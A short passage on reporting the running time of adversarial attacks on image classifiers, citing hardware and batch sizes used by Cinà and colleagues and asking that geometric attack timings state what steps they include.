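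Running time is still useful if the report gives enough detail to repeat the measurement. Cinà and colleagues report using an NVIDIA V100 graphics card with 16 GB of memory and batch sizes of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNet. A report on a geometric attack test should also state whether the time includes landmark detection and spline fitting, and should list the time to the first error separately from the time to the finished image.
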